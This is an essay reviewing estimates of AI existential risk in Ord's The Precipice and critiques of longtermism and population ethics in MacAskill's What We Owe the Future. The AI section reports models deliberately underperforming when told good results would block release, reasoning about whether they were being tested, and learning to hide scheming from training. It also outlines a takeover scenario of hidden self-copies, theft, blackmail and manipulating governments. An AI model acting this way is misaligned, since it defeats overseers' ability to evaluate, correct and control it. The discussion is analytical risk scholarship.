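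Sceptics mock the idea that this machine would be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to notice that nobody wants it to. Ord answers that it would notice, and would deceive people for that reason. Nobody knows how to build a system that would change its aims, instead of its tactics, when it noticed that they conflicted with what people want.

An AI system wouldn't need robots either. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control of large parts of the world by persuading other people to fight for them. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the chapter, includes Ord's illustration of how a machine might gain control. The system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, so that nobody can delete them all. It takes over millions more machines, uses them to steal money, and pays or blackmails people to work for it. Human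 criminals have already done all of these things online. In the last stage, which is more speculative, the system might improve its own intelligence, invent weapons, manipulate heads of government, or have its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction.

Ord argues that a few researchers who don't believe in the danger would be enough to get such a machine built. Others might accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster if they expected to collect most of the benefits, and governments that distrust each other face the same temptation.

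Many experts were not worried. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, for example, had called the idea "very much a fringe argument". Ord pointed to prominent researchers who disagreed, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and again to the 2016 survey. In it, 70 per cent of respondents agreed with Russell's broad argument that advanced AI might be dangerous, and 48 per cent wanted society to give safety research more priority, while 12 per cent wanted less. Half thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

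Ord thought the two camps agreed more than they seemed to. He wrote that both expected AGI to be decades away, and that the worried side typically asked for research rather than regulation. They disagreed about whether to start preparing. At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, everybody agreed to make "conservative" assumptions, but half meant assuming slow progress and the other half meant assuming the danger might come soon.

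This part of the chapter has not held up well. By 2026 Ord himself thought there was about a one in five chance of world-changing AI within five years, and he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. His more basic point, that disagreement among experts is no reason to treat a risk as zero, doesn't depend on the camps having similar views.

### Half times a fifth

Ord multiplied two guesses. He bases the first, a one in two chance of AGI within the century, on what he calls "the overall view of the expert community", and a survey supports it, though the survey is shaky. The second, a one in five chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, rests only on the argument above, which shows how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is. Ord says that his numbers draw on more than he could fit into the chapters, so a reader can't reconstruct them from the book.

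| Chance of AGI within the century | Catastrophe given AGI: 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | **10%** | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |

Nearly all the serious disagreement is about the chance of catastrophe given AGI. Ord puts it at one in five, so revising it could multiply his answer by as much as five or shrink it to almost nothing. Revising his one-in-two chance of AGI could at most double the answer.

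Ord argues that someone who puts the AI risk at one in 100 isn't so far from his own estimate of one in ten. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so a single piece of evidence that is eleven times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would move the sceptic to Ord's figure. That's correct, but equally strong evidence against the danger would move the sceptic to about one in 1,100, which is close to the risks Ord's table gives for nuclear war and climate change.

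### Critics who find it too high

James Fodor, who wrote a long critique of the book in 2020, put the risk at one in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He agrees with Ord that AGI this century is about as likely as not, but gives a one in ten chance to each of three further steps: that the AI gets the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that its rule either kills everyone or lasts for ever. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0005. He asks readers not to take the numbers very seriously, but they show where he differs from Ord.

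Fodor objects that Ord treats intelligence as what decides who holds power. By Ord's own account, humans came to dominate through cooperation and language as well, and human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously. The dictators in Ord's example weren't the cleverest people of their day. They used political or military talent to take over existing organisations, and Fodor doubts that a machine without a body could inspire the loyalty this requires. An AI safety researcher replied that the argument depends little on the word "intelligence", because future AI may have more of whatever mix of abilities lets someone dominate the world. The researcher added that people can be charming or frightening through a screen.

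Fodor's objection about motive is better. Ord's machine resists being switched off because it relentlessly maximises a reward. People mostly settle for what is good enough, follow habits and avoid risks, and an AI might do so too. Even some researchers who worry about AI agreed that the book's argument was weak here. One of them thought that nobody would train anything close to a perfect maximiser, and that the more realistic danger was a system picking up goals in training that nobody had chosen. Ord has since moved in this direction. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he lists two ways a goal can go wrong, and the first is that the system learns something other than what its makers tried to teach. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes identify a dog partly from the converging lines of the room, because people tend to photograph dogs from above.

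Fodor also doubts that an AI's rule would be permanent, since its goals might change as human goals do. This seems his weakest objection. A system with the means and motive to subjugate humanity would probably also have the means and motive to stay in charge, so a one in ten chance for this step looks much too low.

In 2020 Fodor also thought that deep learning, the method behind AlphaZero, had serious theoretical limits because it was task-specific and needed a clear measure of success, which is often missing outside games. The researcher who defended Ord on power bet that systems would work well without such a measure within five years, and ChatGPT did so about two and a half years later.

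The same researcher tried Fodor's method and estimated about a 1 per cent chance of a single AI seizing control. When he pictured many AI systems taking over together, he could merge two of the steps, and got 8 per cent. Splitting a story into more steps tends to lower the estimated probability, because people rarely rate any one step as close to certain, and because a list of steps describes only one way of reaching the disaster.

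Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built his estimate much more carefully, in six steps. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, it would be possible to build powerful AI agents (65 per cent), that there would be strong incentives to do so (80), that aligned agents would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive (40), that some would seek power in damaging ways (65), that this would grow until humanity had lost control (40), and that the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe (95). The product is about 5 per cent. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, which is close to Ord's. He used a different method, although he is a friend and colleague of people who thought along the same lines.

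### Critics who find it too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. People who share this view think Ord's one in ten is too low.

Part of the gap exists because Ord's figure allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and for serious efforts to reduce the danger. Without those allowances, his estimate would be above one in five.

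The rest is a real disagreement, which Ord traces to a scenario Yudkowsky developed around 2000, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. In the scenario, someone runs a program that is good only at improving its own code, and within about a day it becomes a superintelligence. It can't even read English at the start, and its makers have no chance to watch and correct it, so they have to get its values exactly right beforehand. Ord noticed about fifteen years ago that much of the danger in this scenario came from the self-improvement. What AI companies do now is slower and involves people throughout, so he thinks it looks "somewhat safer". That is a good reply to the old scenario, but it doesn't show that the slower process is safe.

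### Forecasters and AI researchers

The most elaborate attempt to get better numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on the various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events over a few months or years. They made forecasts, argued in teams and then forecast again. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, a gap that barely narrowed over months of argument.

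Both numbers are well below Ord's, but his estimate also covers outcomes that the tournament's question excluded, such as billions of people living permanently under an AI's control. The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The AI experts put it at 12 per cent and the superforecasters at about 2 per cent.

It is unclear how far to trust the superforecasters here, because their records come from short-range questions. They also did poorly on one early test, giving a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave 8.6 per cent, and AI systems did it in July 2025. But someone can underestimate how fast AI will progress and still be right that it won't end in catastrophe.

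AI researchers as a group fall between the superforecasters and Ord. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey with 738 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked different groups differently worded questions.

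| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | within 100 years | 10% |
| Fodor, 2020 | the same | within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | extremely bad long-run effect | no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% |
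| AI researchers, 2023 | the same, because people can't control AI | no date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The 2023 question about the next hundred years is the closest match to Ord's, and its median was 5 per cent, half his figure. The mean was about 14 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. Another group of researchers was asked about a disaster caused by loss of control of AI, with no date set, and gave a median of 10 per cent. A third group was asked the same question without the cause, and its median was 5 per cent. The 10 per cent can't be right if the 5 per cent is, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The researchers seem to have found the disaster easier to believe when the question named a cause.

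The estimates depend just as much on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. People who thought the risk was much lower would mostly have chosen other careers.

### Can such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, but there are no past cases of AGI to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a feeling expressed as a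 number. Good forecasters have proved themselves on common events, and nobody can check whether their skill extends to something that has never happened. Even a long record would be weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities, because a forecaster who says 1 per cent when the true probability is one in 10,000 scores almost as well as one who gives the correct figure.

The argument gives strong reason to distrust the second decimal place of 0.38 per cent, and fairly strong reason to distrust Ord's one in five. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions based on such numbers, and should prefer policies that make sense whatever the true risk is. That won't settle every case, because a government that permits a dangerous experiment when nobody can quantify the danger has in effect treated it as small. Someone deciding about a moratorium needs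 some view of whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in 10,000.

Ord's recent writing on when powerful AI will arrive partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, he tells planners to stop looking for a best guess and to prepare for the whole credible range of dates. He also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. But volcanologists can study earlier eruptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no equivalent.

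### What has changed about when AGI arrives

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did when Ord finished the book. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' expected wait fell by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Forethought reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI very soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, then had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, a date that would have counted as early before ChatGPT.

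Ord's median forecast for the arrival of "transformative AI" is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He defines the term as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

Ord has reasons for keeping the range so wide. In 2024 he suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn by imitating human text. By late 2025 he said that a second stage of training, using reinforcement learning, was helping them past that level in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In the July 2026 interview he was impressed that AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but said it hadn't shown that it could decide which questions were worth asking. AI has advanced considerably in mathematics since that interview. He also thought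 explosive self-improvement by AI was credible but unlikely, since research takes more than fast programming and may still need major breakthroughs. A day after the interview, Wiblin (2026) recorded a review of the year's evidence and listed the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy real-world work among the four biggest open questions.

Even so, Ord's new range implies a much higher chance of AGI than the book did. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI takes more than a hundred years, there is a 90 per cent chance that it comes within that time. The book gave a 50 per cent chance for AGI, which is a lower bar. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI is still one in five, the AI risk rises from 10 to 18 per cent, and the total for all risks rises from about one in six to about one in four. For the AI risk to remain one in ten, the chance of catastrophe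 given AGI would have to fall to about one in nine.

### What has changed about whether it would be aligned

The early arrival of advanced AI would leave less time to prevent misalignment, but it is not in itself evidence that AI will be misaligned. The relevant evidence is how AI systems behave and how people build them, and since 2020 it has been mixed on both counts.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord began with the encouraging changes. The leading AI systems were now language models rather than game-playing systems that pushed relentlessly for a win. Language models predict text and don't inherently pursue goals, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on around a trillion words, much of it people judging other people's behaviour. In the book, he had worried about how to get human values into a machine at all. Now that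 the models contained a great deal of information about human values, he saw the problem as "making them care".

That resolves one step in the book's argument, but it doesn't address Ord's answer to the sceptics' joke, in which the machine understands what people want and pursues something else. In the same talk, he mentioned a warning sign, a chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023 that threatened a journalist with revenge for a negative story and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was simulating a vengeful character and wasn't really seeking revenge. He was more troubled by the race that followed between Microsoft and Google, which he feared would push AI labs into riskier releases. He welcomed governments' new interest and judged the overall change in AI risk "mixed".

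By November 2025, some of the good news no longer held. Ord said in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that reinforcement learning had made language models behave more like agents again, which he found sad. He described tests of a model called o3 by Apollo Research, a safety organisation working with OpenAI. The model writes out its reasoning in something close to plain English before it answers, and there it often considered whether it was being tested and what the testers wanted to see. When it was told that it wouldn't be released if it did too well at a certain task, it sometimes did badly on purpose. Ord also said that when OpenAI tried to train scheming out of a model, the model learned not to get caught. He now called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative", but allowed that alignment might turn out not to be so hard.

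These tests support the book's claim that capable systems will sometimes deceive people when it serves a goal. They don't show a system with a lasting plan to take power. The researchers caught the deception because they could read the model's reasoning. Ord calls that readability a gift that came about by luck rather than through safety work. In Wiblin's (2026) summary of the July interview, Ord thinks research that gave up readable reasoning for a real gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever conducted.

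In the same interview, he gives reasons to worry about AI that helps build its successors, even without an intelligence explosion. Its abilities might grow faster than the means of controlling them. A misaligned model could pass its aims on to the next one. Society would have less time to learn from small accidents before large ones happened. The leading company could also pull far ahead of its rivals, and that prospect encourages all of them to race.

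Ord has also become less sure which AI danger is the worst. In 2025 he listed three besides an AI seizing control: a person using AI to seize power, terrorists using it to build a biological weapon, and humans gradually losing influence as machines earn a growing share of income. He said he didn't know which of the four posed the most risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* had already asked which AI dangers the one in ten covers, a question that matters more now that he is weighing several.

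Ord has not published a new number. In 2024 he told an audience that none of his estimates had moved very far. Because he said he had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten, an estimate of 18 per cent would still be given as one in ten.

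## Does the argument of What We Owe the Future succeed?

*The Precipice* is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks why the far future should matter so much and whether we can change it. He rests his case on three premises: that future people matter morally, that there could be very many of them, and that we can improve their lives. He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, and says that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". He concludes that the long-term future is a key moral priority, which is the weaker form of longtermism.

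### The three premises

MacAskill illustrates the first premise with an example from Parfit. A hiker drops a bottle on a trail and knows that a child will one day cut herself on the broken glass. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. "Harm is harm," he writes, and he compares distance in time to distance in space. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander repeats another writer's sequel, in which the hiker returns ten years later, sees a child cut herself on the glass, and anxiously asks her age. He is relieved to hear that she is eight, because she didn't exist when he dropped the bottle.

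MacAskill supports the second premise by counting 50 quadrillion people over the next 500 million years. He prints five pages of small human figures, each standing for ten billion people, and says the full number would fill 20,000 pages. He also asks readers to imagine living every human life in order. Nearly all of those lives would still lie ahead. In an essay on longtermism, he asks what someone living them all would want us to do now about carbon emissions and dangerous technologies.

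MacAskill claims only that future people "matter significantly", not that their interests always deserve the same weight as those of present people, as Grace Clover notes in a review of the book in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), an issue of the *Intergenerational Justice Review*.

In a review of *What We Owe the Future* for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) objects that MacAskill's premises don't show that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same argument could be made for almost any group. Plant also objects that MacAskill doesn't define a "key priority" or compare the long-term future with rivals such as global poverty.

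This objection is logically correct, but the argument can be repaired. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) supply the missing steps in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). They start from an expected 10<sup>14</sup> future people, about ten thousand for everyone alive today. If some present actions predictably affect how well those lives go, they can do an enormous amount of good in expectation. If we also have a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can sometimes outweigh, longtermism follows. The repaired argument doesn't apply to philosophers because there are too few of them. But the repair makes the third premise much more demanding, since we now have to be able to improve future lives predictably and on a huge scale.

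The argument also depends on adding up benefits to different people. Some philosophers refuse to weigh many tiny benefits against one person's grave loss. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million gives each possible future person a very small chance of benefiting, while a child who dies of malaria suffers a grave loss. Marina Moreno, writing in the same journal issue as Clover, argues that anyone who rejects adding up benefits in this way has no reason to accept longtermist conclusions.

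### Survival, better values and a formula

City Journal suggests picturing MacAskill's two ways of helping the future on a graph of human wellbeing over time. Ensuring survival makes the line longer, and improving values makes it higher. MacAskill wants the largest possible area under the line.

MacAskill is fairly optimistic about survival. He thinks that even a nuclear war would probably leave places like New Zealand standing, and that the survivors of a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still have modern crop seeds and the knowledge that farming works. Parts of Hiroshima had electricity again within a day of the bomb. His main worry about recovery is fuel, because people have already burned most of the easily accessible coal, and there may be enough left for only one more industrial revolution. He also fears a long technological stagnation, in which humanity would remain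 able to make terrible weapons without ever learning to defend against them.

MacAskill compares values to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only briefly before it sets. A delegate at the American constitutional convention in 1787 could have changed the constitution with a good speech, but it is now very hard to amend. He thinks the world's values may now be at a similar early stage, and that AI could fix them in place.

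He compares possible changes by multiplying three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per year, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define them exactly. Suppose an event increases the duration of some feature of the world by Δ*T*, to a total of *T*, and so increases the value it contributes by Δ*V*. Then:

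- significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T*/*T*

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is Δ*V*, the value the event adds. In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2. The two extra periods are worth 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 9/2. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, which matches the total value of the extra periods.

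Under these definitions, *T* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the value per year times the number of extra years. Suppose a reform worth one unit a year lasts a million years, but would have come 300 years later without the reformers. Contingency is then 0.0003 and the product is 300. If the reform had lasted only a thousand years, contingency would be 0.3 and the product would still be 300. Lasting a long time therefore adds nothing unless the change would otherwise have taken a long time to come.

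MacAskill and colleagues also warn that it is a mistake to estimate the three factors separately and multiply the averages. Suppose a new moral idea is equally likely to be a ten-year fashion that nobody else would have started or a thousand-year tradition that would have begun at the same time anyway. It adds either ten years or none, so five on average. Multiplying its average persistence of 505 years by its average contingency of one half gives about 252 years instead. The same error could easily arise with real moral ideas, because the ones that last may be the ones that many people would have reached independently.

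### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery. The Greeks and Romans never seriously considered it, despite their moral philosophy, and hardly anyone in the New World called for it before 1700. Benjamin Lay (1682–1759), a Quaker with dwarfism who lived in a cave, was one of the first to do so. Lay persuaded other Quakers, they persuaded people in Britain and America, and Britain then pressed much of the world to abolish slavery.

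Some historians think that slavery was doomed because industrial capitalism had no use for it. MacAskill answers with figures, quoted at length by Astral Codex Ten, that make it hard to see abolition as Britain following its economic interests. Before abolition, Britain's colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined, and abolition raised the British price by about half. To pass the 1833 act, the government promised slave owners £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and it didn't finish repaying the loan until 2015. From 1807 to 1867, enforcing abolition abroad cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income each year.

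But if the British campaign had failed, other campaigners might have succeeded a little later. Alexander accepts that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner, but he is much less sure that it would have lasted until 1950 without them. Plant finds it very hard to believe that it would have. He argues that many people in the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights had the same ideas at around the same time, and that somebody else would have made the case for animals if Peter Singer hadn't published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. He allows that, on a generous estimate, the early abolitionists may have brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years. That would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is short compared with the million-year view in the British edition's subtitle.

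Plant's comparison with later movements can't show that abolition was bound to happen, because those movements learned from abolition and some of their founders had been abolitionists. Slave societies had existed for thousands of years without producing a comparable campaign. MacAskill himself takes his side only tentatively and says that scholars still disagree.

Expected value also supports MacAskill's argument. Suppose that, without the early abolitionists, there was a 99 per cent chance that slavery would have ended 300 years later and a 1 per cent chance that it would have lasted a million years. In expectation, they gained the world about 10,300 years without slavery (0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 1,000,000), nearly all of it from the 1 per cent chance. For the 300-year delay to account for more than half of this total, Plant would have to be about 99.97 per cent sure that slavery was going to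 end without them.

The million-year figure is the doubtful part of this calculation. The oldest examples of lasting values in Alexander's review are the Islamic ban on pork, about 1,400 years old, and the influence of Confucianism in China, about 2,000 years old. Muhammad and Confucius also could not foresee how their followers would interpret their teachings. History therefore gives fair support to the claim that people can shape values for centuries or a few millennia, but none to the claim that they can do so for a million years. Schmidt and Barrett call a concern with the next few thousand years "medium longtermism". They find it plausible that well-designed institutions could do good on that scale, and think that going further requires more contested assumptions.

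To go further, MacAskill needs the present to be unlike the past, with society about to become much harder to change. Plant suspects special pleading, since people in every age think their own time is special, and he adds that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that ours is. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) does deny that we live at the most influential time ever. That is compatible with the book, where he claims only that few people will ever have as much influence as we do. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both main arguments in MacAskill's paper and finds its definition of an influential time ambiguous.

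Other reasons to think the present is unusual have nothing to do with AI. At today's growth rate of about 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be 10<sup>86</sup> times larger in ten thousand years, and as Alexander points out, there aren't enough atoms within reach for that. So fast growth must be brief, but values could keep changing after growth stops. Prospect describes another of MacAskill's reasons, that ideas can now travel around the world, as they couldn't between Rome and Han China, but may not be able to travel between settlements scattered across space. That would explain why the present generation could reach everyone. But scattered settlements might also develop different values, as isolated societies did on Earth.

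### Is it good to make happy people?

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Many people find this obvious, and philosophers call it the intuition of neutrality. If it is right, human extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the loss of all later generations makes it little or no worse.

Policy usually follows the same intuition. The Economist notes that when governments decide how much to spend on preventing road deaths, they don't count the children the victims might have had. According to Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), the classical utilitarians also cared about people who were alive or would actually be born, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people who might raise the total.

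Plant thinks that MacAskill conceals this problem by talking about "future people". Someone on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, but whether most people of the far future ever exist depends on us. It isn't clear how anyone could harm or benefit a person who never exists, such as James Bond. The broken-glass example doesn't solve the problem, because the reader assumes that there will be a child on the trail. The eight-year-old in the follow-up example also exists by the time she cuts herself. Plant would have preferred the premise "hypothetical people count", which more readers would have questioned.

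He then goes further and says the third premise looks false. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes who is born. Suppose that if we adopt a policy, Bob will exist instead of Angela. Bob may be happier than Angela would have been, but we haven't made anyone's life better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Taken at face value, the objection that our choices change who will exist would also excuse a government that buries nuclear waste carelessly. Its carelessness changes who will be alive in ten thousand years, but most people would still condemn it for the cancers. Explaining why takes only the modest principle that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is better for them to have better lives. Someone can accept this and still be neutral about adding people, so MacAskill's plan to improve humanity's values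 largely survives the objection.

The argument may still support a weaker duty. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that improving the far future would have the best results, but uses the non-identity problem to question whether we would then be obliged to improve it. If nobody would have a complaint against us for choosing the worse future, the obligation may be weaker than the enormous numbers imply.

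Preventing extinction is different because it changes how many people will exist. Against neutrality, MacAskill mainly asks why creating a flourishing life shouldn't be good if creating a life of suffering is bad. He also has a more formal argument, which Astral Codex Ten reconstructs roughly as follows.

1. It is bad to create a child who will suffer constantly from a terrible illness.
2. Make the illness gradually milder, and at some point creating the child is exactly neutral.
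3. It is better to have a healthy child than a child with this mild illness, which is why doctors tell pregnant women to correct a vitamin deficiency.
4. If having the mildly ill child is neutral and having the healthy one is better, having the healthy child must be good.

The fourth step works only if "neutral" means "exactly as good as having no child". Defenders of neutrality usually mean something looser. For example, careers in law and music might be on a par, so that neither is better, and an extra £100 a year for the lawyer wouldn't make law the better choice. If having a child and having none are on a par in this way, a somewhat better life for the child needn't make having the child the better choice either. So the argument rules out neutrality as exact equality, but not the looser version.

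### The total view and its price

MacAskill ends up close to the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. He gets there partly by ruling out rivals. One rival holds that adding people is good if it raises average wellbeing. Suppose five billion people live in hell with a wellbeing of −100 each, where zero is the point at which life is no better or worse than not existing. On this view, adding five billion more at −90 would be good because it raises the average to −95, but it is obviously not an improvement.

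On another rival view, adding a life is good only if its wellbeing is above some "critical level", say 10. Creating one tormented person at −50 would then make the world worse by 60 points, while creating a hundred people with mildly pleasant lives at 5 would make it worse by 5 points each, or 500 in total. It would therefore be better to create the tormented person than the hundred others.

The total view has its own famous problem, Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which the following worlds illustrate with numbers mostly from Alexander's review.

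| World | People and wellbeing | Total, in billions of points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 500 |
| B | 5 billion at 100 and 5 billion at 80 | 900 |
| C | 10 billion at 95 | 950 |
| Z | 100 trillion at 0.01 | 1,000 |

Going from A to B adds five billion happy people and hurts nobody. Going from B to C makes everyone equal and raises the average. Repeating the two moves leads eventually to World Z, where an immense number of people have lives barely worth living. On the total view, Z is better than A. (Alexander's own series ends with a trillion people at 0.01, but that is too few: their total would be only 10.)

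MacAskill grants that this is unintuitive but doesn't think it refutes the view. He is one of 29 signatories of Spears, Zuber and colleagues' *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*, a statement in *Utilitas* that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Plant worries that readers will take this for a consensus in favour of the total view, which many philosophers still regard as a non-starter. The statement is much weaker than that. Strictly, MacAskill holds a critical-level view with a low but positive level, because he isn't certain which theory is right and gives some weight to several. This amounts to the total view for most practical purposes, but it also has a small version of the problem about the tormented person.

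Plant's complaint about presentation seems fair. MacAskill knows the difficulties and discusses them in his eighth chapter, where he defends the total view in about four pages. But he tells readers at the start that his premises aren't particularly controversial, and most readers have no way of knowing that they are.

### Setiya and Chappell on neutrality

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, centres his criticism on population ethics. His review for the *Boston Review*, *The New Moral Mathematics*, uses a deliberately cautious figure of 8 trillion future people. Even with that figure, a strict utilitarian should prefer cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million to saving a million people today. Setiya thinks the book depends on contentious claims about why those future people matter.

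Setiya defends neutrality by arguing that although we should welcome people's existence once they are born, it doesn't follow that we should have regarded their coming to exist as an improvement beforehand. Parents can be overjoyed with a daughter without believing that the world was missing something before they conceived her. City Journal's reviewer quotes this distinction and asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement. But Setiya denies that a possible life is a good thing waiting to be added, so the reviewer is assuming what is in dispute. Setiya also finds it natural to think that killing 99 per cent of humanity would be almost as bad as killing everyone, which is the reverse of Parfit's judgement.

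This disagreement also explains why MacAskill's calm about near-total disasters horrifies Setiya. In passages reproduced in a blog post called *Population ethics*, Setiya objects that MacAskill expects society to survive a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of us, and that MacAskill says fifteen degrees of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Recovery matters most if nearly all value lies in the far future, but if value lies mainly with people who exist, such a war destroys almost everything that matters. Setiya also objects on factual grounds, writing that the last time the Earth was six degrees warmer than in pre-industrial times was during an extinction that wiped out more than 90 per cent of species.

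In *Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to Setiya, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that Setiya rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion but never mentions the problems with neutrality. If creating happy lives has no positive value, Chappell argues, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for the people now alive could make up for human extinction afterwards. For readers who don't mind this because they would be at the party, he imagines Cleopatra making the same choice two thousand years ago. He adds that neutrality doesn't solve the original problem, because it implies that utopia is merely on a par with the crowded, drab World Z.

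Chappell adds that the same puzzle arises within one life. A very long life of barely pleasant moments could contain more total wellbeing than a century of bliss, but few people would choose it. Treating extra moments as neutral doesn't solve the puzzle, because it implies that an early death is harmless. Neutrality therefore can't solve all such puzzles, but this doesn't show that neutrality about new people is wrong, because a person who dies early loses something and a person who never exists does not.

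A commenter under the post defended neutrality on similar grounds, arguing that we dislike the Cleopatra case because we picture ourselves losing our lives, but that if she had chosen the party, nobody would have been left to lose anything. The commenter added that most living people want humanity to continue, so someone who accepts neutrality can oppose extinction for their sake. Another reply, *Puzzles for some*, argues that the puzzles trouble only those who already accept certain commitments about value.

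Anyone who thinks that a lifeless universe would be worse than a flourishing one, even if everyone alive had agreed to end humanity, has to give up strict neutrality, but doesn't have to accept the total view. Chappell mentions theories in which extra lives add less value as the population grows, and he calls MacAskill's longtermism much weaker than total utilitarianism. But on those theories, the trillions of possible future lives give the book's argument less support.

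Setiya offers an alternative in a talk that Long Now Boston quotes. He says that size doesn't matter in itself, and that we should care about the continuation of the human story because humanity has unfinished business with injustice, ignorance and love. This gives him a good reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on counting possible people. But this view fits badly with his claim that a disaster that kills 99 per cent is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, since only the second ends the story.

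### Alexander's refusal

Alexander compares reading moral philosophy to a mugging in which the philosopher gets you to agree to one harmless claim after another, then proves that you must hand over your wallet. If a series of apparent improvements to World A leads to a horrible result, he will stay in World A. When pressed for a theory, he says that creating people whose lives have negative value is always bad, and that creating people with good but below-average lives is neutral to slightly bad. If MacAskill can prove that this also implies something dreadful, Alexander will switch to other axioms or refuse to apply any of them to extreme cases.

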